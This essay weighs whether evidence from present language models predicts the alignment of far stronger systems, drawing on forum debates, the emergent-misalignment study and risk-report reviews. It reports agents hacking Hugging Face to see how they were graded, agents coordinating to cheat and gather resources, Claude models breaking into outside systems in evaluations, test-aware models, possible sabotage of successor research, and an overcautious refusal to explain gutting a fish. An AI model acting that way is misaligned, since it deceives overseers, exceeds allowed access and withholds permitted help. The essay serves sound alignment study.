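After Barnett's 2023 post, Turner argued about this on the forum LessWrong with, apparently, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. Habryka said "I expect AI to look pretty great until it explodes", and called this a core part of his case that the problem is hard. Turner answered that a theory is weaker if it allows anything to happen before the explosion. He argued that a rival theory with more specific claims about present systems, if it also covers future ones, should be favored as evidence comes in.

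Habryka didn't think he was losing, because his model and Turner's probably made the same predictions for the next few years and so would score equally. Evidence that could favor one model over the other would come later, when there was a decent chance that everyone would be dead. He thought this was unfortunate but didn't break any rule of probability, and he accepted that people still being alive in 20 or 30 years would count against him.

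Turner denied that their predictions were the same. His view of AI risk grew out of the mental model he uses in ordinary research, and he said his estimate of alignment's difficulty rises and falls every week. One of his examples was *steering vectors*, patterns of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a tendency. Turner had predicted the results, and Habryka had expected the opposite. The results matter because some proponents had argued that nobody can remove the dangerous drives from an intelligent system and keep its useful abilities.

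Turner is right that a theory that predicts nothing about present systems would become less credible, just as the theory that allowed a sky of any colour did. But proponents can instead accept Turner's whole account of present networks and add that it will stop being true at some higher level of ability. This combined theory gives every present result the same probability as Turner's does, so none of them counts against it.

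Another participant compared the situation to that of someone who has a good theory of Go but only dabbles in chess. A bad guess about a chess move wouldn't discredit the theory of Go. In the same way, forecasts about today's models, good or bad, would neither support nor discredit a theory about much stronger ones. Proponents who argue this way can no longer cite blackmail or flattery by today's chatbots as evidence.

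The dispute then depends on how plausible the added clause was to begin with. If someone says that a bridge that has carried every lorry so far will collapse under the next one, we want to know what will give way. Proponents answer that a model with unintended goals has a reason to behave well until nobody can retrain it. Only a model that understands its situation and can plan would reason like this, and people can test models for those abilities.

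### Where human feedback might stop working

In the same discussion, Barnett said that in 2019 he had expected it to take a lot of new research to get a model to do what people intended, with few bad side effects, and handle unexpected ethical dilemmas sensibly. He said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the grader is a person or a model trained on people's ratings, had turned out to be roughly enough. He didn't expect it to work up to superintelligence, and he wanted to know where it would fail. If it still worked slightly beyond the human level, people could build trustworthy AIs as capable as themselves and have them help align the next ones. He asked for a prediction that people could check in two to ten years, and said that "at superintelligence" would be disappointingly vague.

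One participant expected the method to fail in systems that are opaque, highly agentic (able to pursue aims over many steps on their own), and highly aware of their situation. The participant rated GPT-4 as opaque but not very agentic, with perhaps a medium awareness of its situation. They also said that an AI in which the method failed wouldn't foolishly carry out requests to the letter, because it wouldn't be stupid.

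This forecast had no date or probability, but people can check its conditions, and models in 2026 come much closer to meeting them. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't find the upper limit of its abilities. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and METR thought it probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. As for awareness, Mythos 5's successor considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of AISI's cases.

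In July 2026, systems of this kind failed in roughly the way the participant had described. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This can't be explained as foolish literalness. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list the hacking among the events of the first year after the book's publication, along with groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Kapoor and Narayanan call their own view a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. Better isolation might well have prevented the break-in, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents were trying to do.

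The incident counts against critics' expectation that ordinary training would keep working in agentic systems. It also counts slightly against the expectation that AI would look great until a catastrophe, since it looked bad well before one. It doesn't show that human feedback in particular failed, because these agents had presumably also trained on tasks that a program scores, which could have taught them to focus on graders.

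### Why lessons might not carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares think language models are worth studying, but that it would be a mistake to be confident the lessons will transfer to superintelligence. AIs may start to modify themselves or build other AIs, which could make what people have learned about the old ones useless. Even before that, a new algorithm could produce a more capable kind of AI that has little in common with today's.

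Both could happen, but they are reasons to discount bad conduct as well as good. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith similarly complains that people worried about alignment often treat incidents such as the bizarre behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the absence of more such incidents as evidence that it is easy. He allows that it would be consistent to treat neither as evidence and use the incidents only as illustrations.

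Thane Ruthenis made a more radical argument in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He said the old warnings are about agents that can plot in secret as people do, while the reassuring findings are about whatever present training produces. He accepted those findings, and even thought developers could safely make language models a thousand times larger if they kept training them the same way. But he believed that the same limit on the models' abilities made them safe and would keep them from ever making great scientific discoveries, so removing it would also remove the safety.

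A reader replied that "nearly no data" was an overstatement, because careful experiments on present models could provide evidence about powerful systems even if chatbots' everyday behavior might not provide much. Ruthenis conceded that he might have chosen the title for effect, but mostly stood by the argument.

Later events have made his distinction harder to maintain. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a line of language models, yet they made plans and acted on them in the world, so they have at least some of the properties that worried him. To the extent that they are the kind of system the old warnings described, their conduct, good or bad, is evidence about that kind of system.

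Evidence from today's models may also transfer to later ones one step at a time. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned but that he remains very worried about future ones. A more hopeful reader replied that each trustworthy model can help to align a slightly smarter successor. Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope, but he worried that a misaligned model could sabotage the research on its successor long before it was strong enough to take over by itself. He also thought the gap between one model and the next was growing, which would make each step harder.

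Another reader objected that the second worry depends on the units. If the length of the tasks that AIs can do doubles at a steady rate, the gap grows when we measure it in hours and stays the same when we count doublings. But even equal steps add up. If each has a 95 per cent chance of going well, ten in a row have a chance of

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

so a good record supports confidence in the next model much better than it supports confidence in the tenth.

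People who all worry about AI can still interpret the same behavior very differently. Hubinger wrote that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. A reply, apparently by Yudkowsky, said the model had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to a typical human.

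### What people said would change their minds

Several people have named results that would move them, mostly in late 2023, so we can check whether any of these have happened.

Vojta Kovarik, commenting on Barnett's post, thought that language models already cared about people's preferences, and that the dispute had always been about making powerful AIs care robustly. He said he would revise his view if developers could make language models that nobody can jailbreak, without adding filters on their inputs or outputs. No developer has done this. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that no company had managed to prevent jailbreaks, and that the best jailbreakers often succeeded within hours of a model's release. In 2026, Anthropic still deployed its general-release models with cyber safeguards that it could disable for testing, so it wasn't relying only on the models' own refusals.

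Meeting Kovarik's condition would be stronger evidence than failing to meet it. If a model resisted every attempt to manipulate it for years, shallow care would be a poor explanation. But a successful jailbreak doesn't show that a model cares about nothing, since people who care deeply about their savings still hand them to con artists.

Ruthenis said in the discussion of his post what he would count as significant evidence against his model. An AI would have to run into an unsolved mathematical problem while writing software, recognise it, and work out new theory until the software worked about as well as a human programmer could have made it. AIs would have to do this routinely in most fields, as easily as GPT-4 could write a graduate-level essay, while still resembling present systems and keeping what he saw as their built-in safety.

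AI has come a long way towards the first part. Models now solve open problems in mathematics and write very large programs with little help. The second part looks worse, because he meant systems that don't scheme, and it is hard to say that of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. So far, ability has increased while safety has declined, roughly as he predicted. But he also expected that getting there would take a new approach, and developers got this far by continuing to build on language models.

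Turner offered to bet on further experiments and listed some of his expectations, without attaching probabilities. He thought that most of a model's alignment comes from its training data, that models generalise roughly as a naive person would expect, and that a grader doesn't have to be very good to produce the desired behaviour. The last expectation has held up fairly well in ordinary use, though the experiments with o3 suggest that more reinforcement can also make a model more attentive to its grader.

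Barnett's bet was about whether models could tell good outcomes from bad. His question about human feedback also implies a condition, since he said it would be terrible if the method failed before AIs reached the human range. It is hard to say whether that has happened, because models of 2026 are far better than people at some things and worse at others, so they didn't enter the human range at any one moment. Habryka's condition is clearer, but nobody can check it until between 2043 and 2053.

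AI companies are often no more specific. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they don't make structured claims about risk that others can verify or falsify. She says there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment benchmark has only learned to game it.

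### What insecure code did to a chatbot

Yudkowsky and Soares have conceded that one experiment on present models, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), was good news. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including admiration for Nazis and the opinion that AIs should enslave people. The original GPT-4o didn't do this.

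The researchers also made a version of the examples in which the user asks for insecure code for a class on computer security. Training on that version did not have the same effect, although the assistant's code was just as insecure. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would slip bad code to an unsuspecting user, and to have applied it elsewhere. (A naive person would hardly have expected this, so the result is an exception to Turner's rule about how models generalise.)

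If many kinds of bad conduct go together in a model, many kinds of good conduct may too, and developers who train one of them could get the others with almost no extra training. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a positive update, though a minor one. They take it to show that relatively weak AIs may be more useful than they would have expected.

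They give two reasons why it doesn't matter much for superintelligence. One is that they doubt the model's internal sense of "goodness" is the real thing. For instance, it might give too much weight to what people approve of and too little to uncomfortable truths. They mention the language model Llama 2, which refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They doubt we would like the result if a superintelligence pursued such a version of goodness as hard as it could.

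The other is that a model can have a concept of goodness that doesn't motivate it, or doesn't motivate it reliably. A little training makes a model profess virtue or vice, depending on the training. They compare these virtuous and vicious characters to masks, and say that what matters is whatever selects between them.

The first reason is good if the AI will reshape the world according to its own idea of goodness, but much weaker if it only has to follow instructions and leave people in charge. The experiment seems to slightly weaken the second reason, the old distinction between knowing and caring. Changing something about the model's sense of good and bad changed its answers to a wide range of questions, so that sense did affect its behavior. But the change took only 6,000 examples, which is hardly a sign of stable character. Betley and colleagues also showed that bad conduct spreads, while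 the hope is that good conduct will. A more direct test would be to train a model to be scrupulous in one narrow area and see whether it then does better in unrelated edge cases.

Since Yudkowsky and Soares drew even a minor conclusion from this, they can't also hold that present models provide no evidence at all.

### The dangerous situations an AI will meet

Carlsmith asks whether an AI will reject dangerous options when it really has them, which is a narrower question than whether its motives are good. An AI has a dangerous option, in his sense, when it could get away with something like resisting shutdown, escaping or seizing power.

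Carlsmith imagines two AIs. One is moved by honesty, and the other by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same honest conduct throughout training and testing. In some situations, the two would act differently. Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky and Soares's book as arguing that this is close to fatal, because an AI's motives have to be exactly right. He thinks the difference matters only if it appears in a dangerous situation that the AI will meet, and if the AI then does something catastrophic rather than merely odd. Image classifiers already make mistakes that no human would make, and can still be reliable enough to use on pictures unlike those they were trained on.

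This question is easier to test because it is about conduct, so nobody has to decide what the AI really wants. It also covers a limited range of situations, which people can try to list. Researchers can study the general problem with harmless tasks by training a model on one kind of case and measuring how well it chooses in another.

It has its own difficulties, which Carlsmith acknowledges. Nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over the world, so the tests have to use harmless stand-ins, and a model that is only pretending to be aligned might treat these differently. The required reliability is also far higher than for pictures of cats. If a model misbehaves at a rate p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is

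(1 − p)^n

which falls to about 5 per cent when p is 3 ÷ n. So 3,000 clean tests make a rate above 1 in 1,000 hard to believe, but they are compatible with a rate of 1 in 100,000. A widely used AI that met a million dangerous situations would then still choose wrongly about ten times.

The answer also depends on which situations people count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That puts the rate below one in 100 million, but most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. An earlier search had covered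 about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet during a security evaluation. It found three of the four cases, or about 1 in 47,000. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, with internet access in every run, the figure was 9 in 43, or 21 per cent. These figures come from different models and set-ups, so they aren't strictly comparable. But Carlsmith's question is about situations like the last one, so an average over everything a model does wouldn't answer it.

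In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), Rohan Subramani was about 90 per cent confident that present AIs try to do what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He gave an 80 per cent chance that, if so, this will last until early superintelligence, which makes a 72 per cent chance of both. He still thought that the rare exceptions could leave a risk of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Another participant doubted that last step. Kokotajlo asked whether the first claim would also be true of human slaves. Someone in slavery might do what the owner intends nearly all the time and still run away at the first good opportunity, so a high rate of obedience is poor evidence about what happens when that opportunity comes.

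### Safe, or only weak

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

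If that is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), because a model can have a harmful disposition but be too weak to act on it, just as packing can keep a fragile glass from breaking.

The Anthropic report also relies on evidence transferring from weaker models to stronger ones, the same issue that Turner and Habryka disagree about. It claims that experience with previous models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. But it also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

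We may not be able to rely on models' limited capabilities to keep them safe much longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. As models become more capable, claims that they are safe must rest more on how they behave when they could do serious harm.

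### What different results should mean

Some of the observations in this table are already partly available, and others would take years to collect. Entries that mention dangerous situations apply only if the tests used have caught models with known faults.

| Observation | What proponents should conclude | What critics should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Most people find chatbots helpful in ordinary use | Very little, because they expected this | Very little, because a diverging model would be helpful too |
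| For years, nobody can jailbreak the leading models, even without filters | Good conduct is more robust than they thought, and divergence is less likely | Their optimism about present training has passed a hard test, though stronger systems could still differ |
| Models that take a situation to be real keep passing up good chances to deceive or escape | Present training produces dangerous divergence less often than they expected | Present models are safer than their opponents feared, and the next generation probably is too |
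| Capable agents often do harm that they can describe as harmful | Present training does produce divergence, though the motives needn't be alien | Good conduct in ordinary use was a poor guide to these situations |
| Training in one kind of good conduct improves conduct in unrelated edge cases | Developers can shape a model's character more easily than they thought, at least at this level of ability | Good conduct may come as a bundle, but they still have to show that it survives further training |
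| Misconduct in dangerous situations becomes more common with each generation | Their forecast for much stronger systems is more credible | They can't rely on the milder record of weaker models |
| Misconduct in dangerous situations becomes rarer over several generations | A sudden failure later on is less likely, and they need a better account of what would cause it | Evidence does seem to transfer, at least from one generation to the next |
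| No catastrophe happens while models are too weak to cause one | Nothing about the models' motives | Nothing about the models' motives |
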